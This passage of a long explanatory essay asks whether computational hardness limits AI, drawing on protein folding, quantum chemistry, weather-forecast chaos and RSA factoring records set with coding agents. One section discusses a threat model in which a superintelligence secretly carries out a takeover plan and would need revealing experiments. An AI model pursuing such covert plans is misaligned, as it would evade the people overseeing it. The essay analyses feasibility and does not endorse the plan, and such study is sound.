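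These programs still have trouble with the many proteins that change shape as they work. AlphaFold usually predicts only one shape for each protein, but some proteins can switch between two quite different folds. In 2024 researchers tested AlphaFold on seven of these fold-switching proteins that were not in its training data, and it found both folds for only one. Newer programs such as Microsoft's BioEmu, which was trained partly on simulations of protein movement, generate many possible shapes for one protein.

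About a third of human proteins contain long stretches with no fixed shape. AlphaFold usually marks these with low confidence, which is useful, but a full description would include how often each stretch takes each of its many shapes and how those frequencies change when it interacts with another molecule.

Proteins with few known relatives are harder to predict too. AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops sharply when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences. Designed proteins, which have no natural relatives, are a partial exception because their shapes are often so regular that programs predict them well.

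A test published in 2025 suggests that the programs have learned less physics than their accuracy implies. Researchers altered the part of a protein that holds a small molecule so that the molecule should no longer bind there, but AlphaFold 3 still put it in the same place.

### The cost of describing electrons

AlphaFold could learn from thousands of solved structures and hundreds of millions of related sequences. A new battery material or catalyst has no comparable evolutionary record, so chemists often have to calculate its properties from the behaviour of its electrons. Erwin Schrödinger published the basic equation for this behaviour in 1926. Three years later, Paul Dirac wrote that the remaining difficulty in chemistry was that the exact equations were too complicated to solve, and called for practical approximations.

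Electrons are difficult to describe exactly because they affect one another, so the description must cover every combination of their positions. On a grid with 10 points in each direction, or 1,000 in all, describing one electron takes 1,000 numbers, describing two takes a million, and describing the 28 electrons in one unit of table salt takes 10^84, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

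Chemists usually describe electrons more compactly, by the ways they can occupy a limited set of orbitals, but the number of combinations still grows exponentially. In the simplest useful description, propane has 26 electrons and 23 orbitals, which gives about 1.3 trillion combinations. Researchers reported an exact calculation of this size in 2024. Butane, which has one more carbon atom and two more hydrogen atoms, has about 11,000 times as many combinations as propane.

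Density functional theory, the most widely used approximation, avoids these combinations. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the electron density, the average number of electrons per unit volume at each point in space, is enough in principle to determine a molecule's lowest energy. On the grid above, storing the density takes 1,000 numbers, however many electrons there are. But nobody knows the exact formula for calculating the energy from the density. Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved in 2009 that a fast, exact formula that worked for every system could also be used to solve NP-hard problems. Chemists therefore use approximate formulas, which work well for many materials and badly for some.

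Some neural networks are trained on the results of density functional calculations and then used in their place. In 2025 Meta and its partners released more than 100 million such calculations, which had taken about six billion processor-hours. Networks trained on such data can be thousands of times faster than the original method, but they reproduce its errors and may fail on molecules unlike those in the training data.

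Another approach is to learn a better formula for the energy. Microsoft trained one, called Skala, on results from slower, more accurate methods. In 2025 it predicted the energy needed to separate small molecules into atoms with an error of about one kilocalorie per mole, which chemists regard as accurate enough for most purposes. It takes about as much computing time as the simpler density functional methods.

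### Would these costs limit a superintelligence?

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal argued that the amount of computation such calculations need would limit even a superintelligence. The main example was the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. It helps determine the colour of an LED and the light a solar cell can absorb. A simple density functional method called LDA often gets it wrong by a factor of two. A more accurate method, GW, was still off by 7% for calcium oxide and 11% for zinc oxide.

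If N is the number of electrons, the cost of LDA grows roughly as N³ and that of GW as N⁴. Assuming that LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core machine, titotal estimated these times:

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

No known method could guarantee an error below 1% for any material in a practical time, and titotal saw no reason to assume that a superintelligence would find one. *Complexity no Bar to AI* recounts that the writer Ramez Naam had already used the amount of computation that molecular calculations require to argue against an intelligence explosion.

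Next, titotal applied the argument to Yudkowsky's scenario. To carry it out in secret, an AI would have to predict how people, proteins, tiny machines and the human body would behave, and get every step right within the first few attempts. By titotal's estimate, there was a more than 99% chance that at least one step was beyond any practical calculation. In that case the AI would need experiments, which take time, can go wrong and might reveal the plan. But titotal did not conclude that an AI could never take over, and suggested watching for such experiments.

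Some critics replied that AlphaFold had already defeated this kind of argument, since the exact equations for a protein can't be solved in practice either. titotal answered that AlphaFold had shown only that one problem was easier than people thought. AlphaFold also had evolutionary records to learn from, which weakens the comparison. Another objection was that a method that can't guarantee 1% accuracy for every material may still achieve it for a particular one. A designer can choose materials whose properties are easy to predict and leave a margin for error. This is a strong objection to the general claim that a superintelligence could not design useful molecules, but it does not show that a long plan would work without tests.

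Others pointed out that a superintelligence needs only to do better than people, just as a chess champion wins without playing perfectly. They added that it might choose a different plan. In reply, titotal agreed that it might, but said that anyone who relies on this should describe a plan that would work.

Results since 2023 have weakened the premise about how much computation is needed. titotal expected neural networks trained on density functional results to be faster but no more accurate, though better formulas might improve accuracy. Skala is one such formula, but its best results are for small molecules and do not show how accurately band gaps can be calculated.

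The claim that designers would still need experiments has held up better. In 2025 Microsoft researchers described MatterGen, a program that proposes new crystals with chosen properties. They asked it for a material with a stiffness of 200 gigapascals, and a laboratory made one of its suggestions and measured its stiffness at 169 gigapascals.

However, experiments themselves are becoming faster. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 chemical reactions for a robotic laboratory and, over six rounds of testing, had reduced the cost of making a protein by 40%.

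## Weather forecasting and chaos

Molecules are hard to simulate because a computer has to consider so many combinations. Weather services, by contrast, have simulated the atmosphere every day for decades, and their forecasts are limited largely by precision. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the description of today's weather grow until the forecast is useless.

Because the atmosphere is chaotic, meteorologists concluded that nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day more than about two weeks ahead. Some scientists also doubted that a machine could forecast by learning from past weather, because it seemed to need far more records than anyone will ever have. AI models trained on about 40 years of records have since proved those doubts wrong. The two-week limit has held so far for real forecasts, although research published in 2026 has reopened the question of whether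 the atmosphere itself imposes it.

### How fast errors grow

A conventional computer forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. The program uses the equations of physics to calculate the state a few minutes later, then repeats the step until it reaches the day being forecast. Jule Charney and his colleagues made the first moderately successful 24-hour forecast of this kind in 1950.

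In 1963 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, showed why weather forecasts must fail beyond some range. The atmosphere never exactly repeats itself, which implies that two almost identical states can lead to quite different weather. The theory does not show how long this takes: it "says nothing about the rate of decay" (Lorenz 1975).

Researchers estimated how fast forecast errors grow by running a computer model twice from slightly different starting states and measuring how quickly the two runs separated. Lorenz did this in 1965 with a model that described the whole atmosphere with 28 numbers. Small errors doubled in about four days, so good forecasts seemed possible a week ahead but not a month ahead. In 1966 Charney and colleagues reviewed similar runs of the three most realistic models then available and settled on a doubling time of five days. At that rate, an error that starts at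 an eighth of the largest error a user can tolerate reaches that size after three doublings, or 15 days. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces the two-week limit to these 1960s studies.

Better models gave shorter doubling times. Joseph Smagorinsky got three days in 1969 from a model that included moisture. Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, found a way to measure the growth without any new runs. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made a ten-day forecast every day, so it had several forecasts for each date, made on different days. Lorenz treated a one-day-old and a two-day-old forecast for the same date as two slightly different states, and followed how far apart their later forecasts drifted over a 100-day period. He assumed that the difference E grows according to

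dE/dt = aE − bE²

where a is the growth rate of very small errors. The second term slows the growth as E approaches the difference between two days chosen at random. Lorenz measured E as the difference in the height at which air pressure falls to about half its sea-level value. The best fit gave a maximum of 110 metres and a doubling time of 2.4 days for very small errors. A difference of 25 metres, already almost a quarter of the maximum, took about 3.5 days to double.

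Lorenz concluded from these figures that ten-day forecasts could become at least as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time, not that forecasting had nearly reached its limit. He described an optimistic view, in which forecasters could ultimately expect some skill more than two weeks ahead, and a pessimistic one, in which each more realistic model would show faster error growth than the last. His ten-day prediction was about right. Zhang, Sun and colleagues report in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019) that the useful range of the best forecasts rose from seven days to about ten in 30 years.

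### From small errors to large ones

A doubling time does not by itself set a firm limit on how far ahead the weather can be forecast. If errors of every size doubled in three days, each halving of the starting error would add three days to the forecast, and forecasters could keep extending it for as long as they could afford better instruments.

In 1969 Lorenz argued that better observations could not extend forecasts indefinitely. Errors in the position of a thunderstorm double in hours or less, and errors in a swirl of dust double in minutes. No observing network will ever record all such features. Lorenz calculated that even if forecasters could observe the large weather systems perfectly, errors in the small features would, after about a day, cause errors in the large systems comparable to those from the imperfect observations of the time. These errors would then grow as usual.

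Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, turns the argument into a sum. A forecasting model divides the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 kilometres wide in the best global models, and treats the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose that observations are perfect, that this simplification is the only source of error, and that forecasts are good for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes removes the old error but leaves errors at the next smaller scale. If those grow twice as fast, they take half as long to do the same damage, so the gain is three and a half days. The next halving adds a day and three-quarters. Even after infinitely many halvings, the range is only

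7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

Lorenz's 1969 argument describes a stronger kind of unpredictability than the chaos of a double pendulum. For the pendulum, each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by the same amount of time. In Lorenz's argument, each halving adds less time than the one before, and the forecast can never extend past a fixed limit.

The factor of one half is Palmer's example, and the true factor depends on how much energy the wind has in eddies of each size. For ordinary three-dimensional turbulence, theory gives about 0.63, so the series in the brackets adds up to 2.7 instead of 2. If small eddies have much less energy than they do in ordinary turbulence, the factor rises to 1 and the sum has no limit. The atmosphere is close to this borderline at scales of thousands of kilometres, but below a few hundred kilometres it behaves more like ordinary turbulence.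 Palmer wrote that nobody knew whether a finite limit follows from the equations of fluid motion. Durran and Gingrich (2014) questioned whether the smallest scales matter most in practice. In simulations of two winter storms, the starting errors were greatest at the largest scales, which suggests that large-scale errors often limit regional forecasts.

Zhang and colleagues tested the limit with two of the most detailed models available. They used ECMWF's operational model to make two sets of ten 20-day forecasts from each of six starting dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. The starting states differed by as much as the real uncertainty in the observations in one set, and by a tenth of that in the other. They also ran one pair of forecasts on an American model with a three-kilometre grid.

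Reducing the starting error tenfold extended useful forecasts by up to five days. With the doubling time that Lorenz found in 1982, the same reduction would have added about eight days. Even a forecast with tiny starting errors had little accuracy left after 15 days. It predicted slightly mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold over most of the United States, but northern Europe had the cold spell and most of the United States was normal or slightly warm. "We believe we have found that limit," Zhang said in a Penn State announcement, putting the limit of forecasting at about two weeks on average.

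These experiments compared a model with itself, which isolates the effect of the starting state from errors in the model's physics. But the result applies to the atmosphere only if errors grow there as they do in the model. According to the group's *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020), two other meteorologists, Žagar and Szunyogh, questioned both the method and the experiments.

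### Waiting for the same weather twice

The oldest way to forecast from past weather needs no physics. A forecaster looks for an analogue, a past day whose weather map matches today's, and predicts that the same weather will follow. Lorenz tried this in the 1960s with five years of twice-daily maps of the Northern Hemisphere and found no good match.

In 1994 the meteorologist Huug van den Dool calculated that it would take about 10^30 years of records to find two atmospheric flows that match, to within observational error, over an area as large as the Northern Hemisphere. The number is so large because the flows have to match in many independent respects. Suppose a past day has one chance in ten of matching today in any one respect. If three respects matter, one day in 1,000 will match, and three years of records should contain a match. If 33 matter, a match occurs once in 10^33 days, or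 about 3 × 10^30 years. For the same reason, it is hopeless to value a house from its closest matches when 20 numbers describe each house. *The prediction of future from the past* likewise concludes that the number of ways a system can vary limits this kind of prediction more than chaos does.

Van den Dool noted that past records do contain good matches for small areas, or for two or three broad features of the flow. He also proposed building a match by combining imperfect ones. If today's map looks like 60% of one past map plus 40% of another, the forecast is 60% of what followed the first plus 40% of what followed the second. He had already found a case in which these constructed analogues gave conclusively better estimates of surface weather in the United States than natural analogues did. IRI's *CPC Constructed Analogue (CA) Statistical Model* describes a seasonal forecasting system built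 on this idea. The system compares past and present using only five broad patterns of sea-surface temperature in each of four successive seasons.

Others used the estimate of 10^30 years more pessimistically. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren’t the Key to Predicting the Current Case* cites it to explain why past El Niño events are poor guides to the next one. This use is fair because the article is about matching whole cases. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the reasons for long-standing scepticism about any forecasting from data.

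### Learning from forty years of records

Modern AI weather models are neural networks that learn how the atmosphere changes over a short step, usually six to 24 hours. Most train on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which has about 40 years of suitable data. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then uses that prediction as the current state and repeats the step, 40 times for a ten-day forecast.

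Such a network does not need a match for today's map in its training data. Over six hours, the weather in one place depends mainly on conditions nearby, and the same patterns occur in many places. GraphCast applies the same learned rules at every point on its grid, so a front crossing the Atlantic in 1985 can help it forecast one crossing the Pacific today. Forty years of six-hourly data provide only about 58,000 maps, but on a one-degree grid these contain nearly four billion local examples, although neighbouring examples are far from independent. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report evidence that AI models learn from similar events in other regions. They also point out that searching for analogues is a form of nearest-neighbour prediction, whereas a neural network fits a smooth rule that also covers the states between its examples.

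Van den Dool's calculation is still correct, and nobody has found two dates when the weather matched across a whole hemisphere. But the premise that forecasting from past data requires such a match was false.

AI models have beaten the best physics-based models on the usual measures for forecasts of up to ten days, and once trained they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster, according to the review of earlier work in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models have also begun to rival physics-based models at estimating probabilities for periods of about a month.

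Hurricanes and typhoons are a harder test. Beucler and colleagues show that two general-purpose AI models predicted a broadly realistic path for Typhoon Saola in 2023 for the first few days but had trouble with the storm's strength, a weakness that ERA5 shares. A small additional model that estimates strength from the surrounding conditions in the forecast recovered much of the missing skill. Google DeepMind has built a model specifically for tropical cyclones, which forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have been able to consult since the 2025 season.

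Beucler and colleagues stress that machine forecasts from past data still involve physics-based models. ECMWF used one to turn scattered observations into the complete maps of ERA5, and weather services generally use one to estimate the starting state of each new forecast. Newer systems such as Aardvark Weather learn to forecast directly from observations, but some of their data come from products that have physics built in. AI models can also do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes, which have no precedent in the training data.

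### Starting conditions chosen afterwards

None of this extends single forecasts of daily weather much beyond ten days. In June 2026, Vonich and Hakim's *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* challenged the two-week limit more directly, reporting GraphCast forecasts with some skill for about 33 days.

Vonich and Hakim did not change GraphCast. They changed the starting conditions, using the weather that came later. Because GraphCast is a neural network, a computer can calculate how a small change in each number at the start would alter the error of the finished forecast. The procedure was as follows:

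1. Start from the ERA5 maps and make a two-day forecast.
2. Compare the forecast with what the weather actually did over those two days.
3. Adjust the starting maps slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat up to 100 times.
4. Lengthen the forecast by three days and continue.

The researchers adjusted the starting weather maps for 732 forecasts, two for each day of 2020, optimising each forecast over 14 days. At ten days, the average squared error was 86% lower than for forecasts from the unadjusted maps, with reductions for individual forecasts ranging from 77% to 91%.

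For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim extended the procedure to 32 days. Those forecasts stayed above the usual threshold for practical usefulness for 27.5 days and remained measurably better than unadjusted forecasts for 33 days. The longer runs needed arithmetic with about 16 significant digits instead of seven, because the adjustments had become too small for ordinary precision.

This does not mean that anyone could have made these forecasts at the time. Someone who knows where a double pendulum is after ten seconds can search for a starting angle that leads there. Finding one shows that such an angle exists, but nobody could have picked it out beforehand with a protractor. GraphCast is chaotic too. When Vonich and Hakim gave it pairs of nearly identical starting states, the difference between its forecasts doubled about once a day from the third day on. At that rate, an error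 grows by a factor of more than 100 million between day 3 and day 30. The height that Lorenz studied would have to be right to within a thousandth of a millimetre on day 3 to be within 50 metres on day 30.

Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that they have no method for finding such starting conditions in real time. But they argue that if small-scale errors destroyed all large-scale predictability within two weeks, no starting state should produce a skilful forecast of the real atmosphere at 30 days. They conclude that the atmosphere is probably predictable at large scales for at least 30 days, and that small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly.

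Some evidence supports this. The adjusted maps contain less than 2% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather they reproduce, too few to store that weather directly. The adjustments were about as large as the normal uncertainty in such maps. On average, they strengthened the tropical circulation, which other evidence suggests is too weak in ERA5.

The main difficulty is that an adjustment can improve a forecast either by correcting a mistake in the starting map or by introducing a new mistake that happens to cancel a fault in GraphCast. To find out which, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted maps to Pangu-Weather, an AI model from the Chinese company Huawei. At four days, where Pangu-Weather gained most, the adjustments reduced GraphCast's error by 62% and Pangu-Weather's by only 21%, and some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts got worse. Part of the gap arises because Pangu-Weather uses one starting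 map instead of two and works on a finer grid. But the two models had gained about equally in an earlier study of a single heatwave, and they no longer did in the larger sample.

A November 2026 follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, confirmed the problem. Vonich and Hakim left the starting maps unchanged and instead made small adjustments to GraphCast's weights, separately for each forecast. The errors fell by a similar amount, so a large improvement from better starting maps does not show that the maps caused the errors.

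They then adjusted the maps and the weights together, but accepted a change to the maps only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. This reduced the gap between the two models' average improvements from 64% to 10%, while GraphCast's forecasts improved about as much as before. Map changes that help both models are more likely to be real corrections. But the procedure still works only in hindsight, because judging Pangu-Weather's forecasts also requires knowing the later weather.

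### Forecasting better without the butterfly

GraphCast is also hard to use as a test of Lorenz's argument because AI models lack the process the argument depends on, the rapid growth of small-scale errors. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig made the differences between starting states 1,000 times smaller than usual. The small-scale differences grew explosively in a physics-based model but not in Pangu-Weather. Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness in four newer AI models that produce sets of possible forecasts, though they tested only one starting date. Errors spread to larger scales in these models, but the models struggled to reproduce the rapid early growth at small scales.

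Hassanzadeh and colleagues argued in August 2026 that this is part of the reason AI models forecast so well. They used a simplified atmosphere that Lorenz had devised, in which eight slow variables, representing large weather systems, interact with 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks of identical design on data from this system, varying only how much of the data each network received. A network trained on all the variables at every time step behaved much like Lorenz's system, with tiny errors growing rapidly. A network trained on only the slow variables, at every tenth step, had no butterfly effect, and its forecasts of those variables were about seven times as accurate.

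The network with less data learns the average influence of the fast quantities without predicting them. It has no fast errors to amplify, so its errors grew at about an eighth of the true rate. ERA5 is coarse in the same way, since it contains weather systems but not individual gusts.

Training on coarse data also allowed neural networks to predict earlier weather from later weather. One such network, trained on ERA5, was skilful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Running the full equations backwards is practically impossible. Friction and mixing smooth out small differences as time goes forwards, so a reversed calculation magnifies small errors.

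The same pattern appeared in Pangu-Weather, which has four separate networks that step forward by 24, six, three or one hours. With only 24-hour steps, its forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days. With one-hour steps, tiny errors grew much as they do in a physics-based model, but the forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days.

This result is weaker evidence than the one from the miniature atmosphere. A nine-day forecast takes nine 24-hour steps or 216 one-hour steps, and the network adds some error at every step. Pangu-Weather's designers therefore intended it to take as few steps as possible. The one-hour network also produced small-scale variation that ERA5 barely contains. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that it shows the true butterfly effect.

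A model without a butterfly effect can make better forecasts, but if unobserved thunderstorms can change next month's weather, they will do so whether or not the model includes them. Slow error growth in an AI model is therefore poor evidence that errors grow slowly in the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim suggest that the models may be right and that small scales may matter less than Lorenz thought. Their best evidence is that the adjusted forecasts matched the real weather and not just another run of the model, but the adjustments were chosen to produce that match.

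### The limit for real forecasts

The two-week figure has always been approximate. Vonich and Hakim cite experiments with detailed physics-based models in which errors levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. The figure also applies only to the weather at a particular time. Lorenz expressly left open whether forecasters could predict slower features, such as the climate of a season, over longer periods. Averaging many forecasts cancels some of the random error, and the average can keep some skill for about 23 days.

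Many users don't need a single exact forecast. Weather services typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states and report how often each outcome occurs. Palmer describes how relief agencies now set a probability threshold in advance and send food and medicine when the forecast chance of a disaster exceeds it. The limit on exact prediction doesn't rule out these uses, just as chaos doesn't stop a machine from balancing a pendulum.

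The limit still stands for a single forecast of a day's weather made in advance, and the hindsight method does not yet offer a way past it. The adjustments for one day resemble only those for nearby days, and most of the resemblance is gone within a day or two. Calculating an adjustment takes ten days of later weather, so it is out of date before anyone can use it. The part of the adjustment that is the same every day is easy to apply in advance, but when Vonich and Hakim added the average adjustment to every starting map, the error fell by only 1–2%.

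## Factoring large numbers

Cryptographers deliberately base their systems on intractability arguments, because an encrypted message is safe only if reading it without the key takes more computation than any eavesdropper has. Much of the internet's security depends on those arguments being right.

The best-known example is RSA, the encryption system that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised at MIT in 1977. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product N and a number e. The sender writes the message as a number, raises it to the power e, divides by N and sends the remainder. The recipient raises that remainder to a secret power d and divides by N again, and the new remainder is the message. This works because the recipient chooses d so that ed leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). For example, if p = 5, q = 11 and e = 3,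 then N is 55 and d is 27. The sender encrypts the message 2 as 8, and the recipient recovers it because 8^27 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55. Anyone who can factor N into p and q can quickly calculate d.

The requirement premise is that an eavesdropper must factor N to read the message. The cost premise states how much computation factoring takes, and the budget premise is that no eavesdropper has that much.

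### Forty quadrillion years

In August 1977 Martin Gardner introduced RSA to the public in his popular magazine column on mathematics. He printed a message encrypted with a 129-digit N, and the inventors offered $100 to the first person to decrypt it. Gardner reported Rivest's estimate that, with the best known algorithm and the fastest computers of the day, factoring a number of about this size would take 40 quadrillion years (4 × 10^16), nearly three million times the age of the universe.

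The number, later called RSA-129, had 426 bits and was not factored until 1994, as the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2019) recalls in *Crown Sterling Claims to Factor RSA Keylengths First Factored Twenty Years Ago*. Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland organised about 600 volunteers, who ran the calculation on some 1,600 computers for eight months. The decrypted message was "The magic words are squeamish ossifrage".

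Eight months instead of 4 × 10^16 years is a speed-up by a factor of about 6 × 10^16. The team estimated the total work at about 5,000 MIPS-years. A MIPS-year is the work done in a year by a machine that performs a million instructions a second, roughly the speed of the VAX-11/780, which went on sale in 1977. One VAX running the 1994 program would therefore have needed about 5,000 years. That figure allows a rough estimate of how much of the speed-up came from the program and how much from the computers.

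| Source of the speed-up | Factor |
|---|---|
| Better methods than the estimate assumed | 8 × 10^12 |
| Pooling 1,600 machines | 1,600 |
| Faster machines, used in their spare time | 5 |

The estimate was for the fastest computers of 1977, which were much faster than a VAX, so better methods account for even more of the progress than the table shows.

Some of that improvement was available almost immediately. The inventors' paper, published in February 1978, described an unpublished method by Richard Schroeppel that takes about e^√(ln N × ln ln N) steps. For a 129-digit number, it needs about 7 × 10^17 steps, or 23,000 years at a million steps a second. By that formula, the estimate of 40 quadrillion years was more than a trillion times too high.

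Rivest based his estimate of the factoring time on the methods and machines of 1977, and the inventors did not treat it as a guarantee. In their paper, they recommended 200-digit numbers to leave a margin for future developments. They estimated that factoring a number of that length would take 3.8 billion years, but a German team factored one in 2005.

Hardware has contributed more since 1994. In 1991 Lenstra needed a few days on a parallel computer to factor RSA-100, a 100-digit number. Paderborn University's program *cuda-mpqs*, which uses a version of the same method, factors it in under a minute on one modern GPU.

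### How the sieves work

Modern methods for factoring a number N look for two different squares that leave the same remainder when divided by N. For N = 1649, 41² leaves a remainder of 32 and 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, which is 80². So (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder. Since 41 × 43 leaves a remainder of 114, N must divide 114² − 80², which equals 34 × 194. N divides neither 34 nor 194, so each must share a factor with N. The largest number that divides both 34 and 1649 is 17, and 1649 = 17 × 97.

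The slow part is finding remainders that combine in this way. They need to be products of small primes, as 32 and 200 are, so that the program can choose a set whose product contains each prime an even number of times. Smaller remainders are more likely to have only small prime factors. The quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance invented in 1981 and the RSA-129 team used, finds suitable remainders efficiently. Volunteers can share this search because each computer can test different numbers without waiting for the others.

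The number field sieve, which grew out of an idea John Pollard had in 1988, uses more advanced algebra to make the numbers smaller still. In 1996 it factored a 130-digit number in about 15% of the time the quadratic sieve would have taken. For large N its running time is roughly proportional to

e^(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

For an 896-bit number, ln N is about 621 and ln ln N about 6.43, which makes the exponent 56.74. For a 1024-bit number the exponent is 60.14. By the formula alone, the larger number therefore takes e^3.40, or about 30, times as long to factor. Trying every possible divisor up to the square root of N would take 2^64, or about 2 × 10^19, times as long for the larger number.

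Around this size, the number field sieve's running time doubles with roughly every 26 extra bits, and each doubling takes more bits as the numbers grow. This growth is slower than exponential but faster than any polynomial, which is why RSA keys are so long. According to Cook's *New RSA number factored*, an 862-bit RSA key is only about as secure as a 74-bit key for an ordinary cipher.

### The records of 2026

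In February 2020 an international team factored RSA-250, which has 829 bits. The work took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on one processor core, spread over tens of thousands of machines (Schneier (2020), *RSA-250 Factored*). Such records help cryptographers choose key sizes, and UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge* noted that RSA keys should already have at least 2,048 bits.

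The record then stood for more than six years. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number, with the help of the company's coding agent, Devin. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude and posted its two prime factors on his web page, *RSA-896*.

| Size in bits | Time by the formula, relative to 896 bits | First public factoring of a challenge number |
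|---|---|---|
| 829 | 0.15 | February 2020 |
| 862 | 0.39 | 3 September 2026 |
| 896 | 1 | 19 September 2026 |
| 1,024 | 30 | none |
| 2,048 | 3.5 × 10^10 | none |

The agents adapted existing open-source programs for the number field sieve to run on GPUs, without inventing a new way to factor. Lu and Weis ran the adapted programs on machines that would otherwise have been idle. The 896-bit calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, as Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. By the formula, the software and processors of 2020 would have needed about 18,000 core-years, so each GPU did the work of some 600 of those cores. The agents mostly saved the skilled labour of rewriting complicated software for different hardware.

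According to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026), Weis said that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with data-centre GPU fleets. The arithmetic supports this. Thirty times 30 GPU-years is 900 GPU-years, or about a month on 10,000 GPUs, though the real figure would probably be higher because larger numbers also need more memory. A 2048-bit key would take about 10^12 GPU-years, or 100,000 years on ten million GPUs.

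That last figure has the same weakness as Rivest's, since it assumes that nobody improves the method. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found a more efficient way to factor 1024-bit keys. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports that longer keys remain secure.

### Attacks that avoid the hard problem

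Nobody has proved that breaking RSA always requires factoring, and in one restricted case it does not. The owner of a key can also sign documents with it, by raising them to the secret power d. Schneier's *Entries Tagged "RSA"* describes 2026 research in which cryptographers forged signatures for a 1024-bit key without factoring N, using 1,380 core-years of computation. The attack does not reveal d, and it fails against the padding that RSA software normally adds to a document before signing.

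Other attacks exploit badly chosen primes. Trail of Bits' *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials* (2026) traced one set of weak keys to a bug in a file-transfer program, which produced primes containing long, regularly spaced runs of zeros. A cipher needs almost every key to be hard to break, so a proof that factoring is hard in the worst case would not be enough to show that RSA is secure.

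A small decimal example shows why this fault makes N easy to factor. The primes 2003 and 5003 multiply to 10,021,009. Someone who suspects the pattern can read the groups of digits as the coefficients 10, 21 and 9, and use school algebra to factor 10x² + 21x + 9 into (2x + 3)(5x + 3). Setting x to 1,000 gives the two primes. Even very long polynomials can be factored quickly, so a larger N with the same fault gives little protection.

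### Does the claim still hold?

The 1977 estimate was badly wrong about how many years factoring would take. But it rested on the claim that nobody knew a fast way to factor large numbers on a classical (non-quantum) computer, and nobody has published one in the 49 years since.

In late November 2026 Scott Aaronson wrote that he had heard from several sources that OpenAI or Anthropic might have found a fast classical method for factoring large numbers. He had not seen the work. Two days later he wrote that the breakthrough he knew specifically about posed no imminent danger to any system in use, according to America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026). Some people traced the rumour to a set of AI-generated papers from Google. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) explains that the papers proved the running time of the number field sieve, which had rested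 on unproved assumptions, but did not make the sieve faster.

AI companies have also made a real discovery. On 2 December the NSA (the US electronic intelligence agency) and two other government offices announced that the companies had found results that affected the security of some cryptography in use but posed no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that both companies had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Neither company disclosed its methods. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or said whether the weaknesses break them.

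RSA may or may not be among them. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA suggests 3072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet be upgraded. The agency would be unlikely to recommend this if it knew of a fast way to factor numbers of that size, but it could still do so if it knew of a smaller improvement in factoring. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, has called for an urgent re-evaluation of cryptographers' projections.

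No theorem rules out a fast method for factoring large numbers. Factoring is not known to be NP-hard, and probably is not, so even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that it is hard. The evidence for its difficulty is that many able people have looked for a fast method and none has published one. Other unproved hardness conjectures rest mainly on the same kind of evidence.

*"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a 2025 essay from the investment firm Pebblebed, argues that hard problems can confine any AI, however capable, just as they keep attackers out of encrypted messages, because "the intractability results don't care how smart they are". That is true of a proved lower bound, but where the only evidence of hardness is that people have failed to find a method, a better mathematician might find one. AI systems have now found weaknesses in some cryptography that human experts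 had missed.

### Quantum computers

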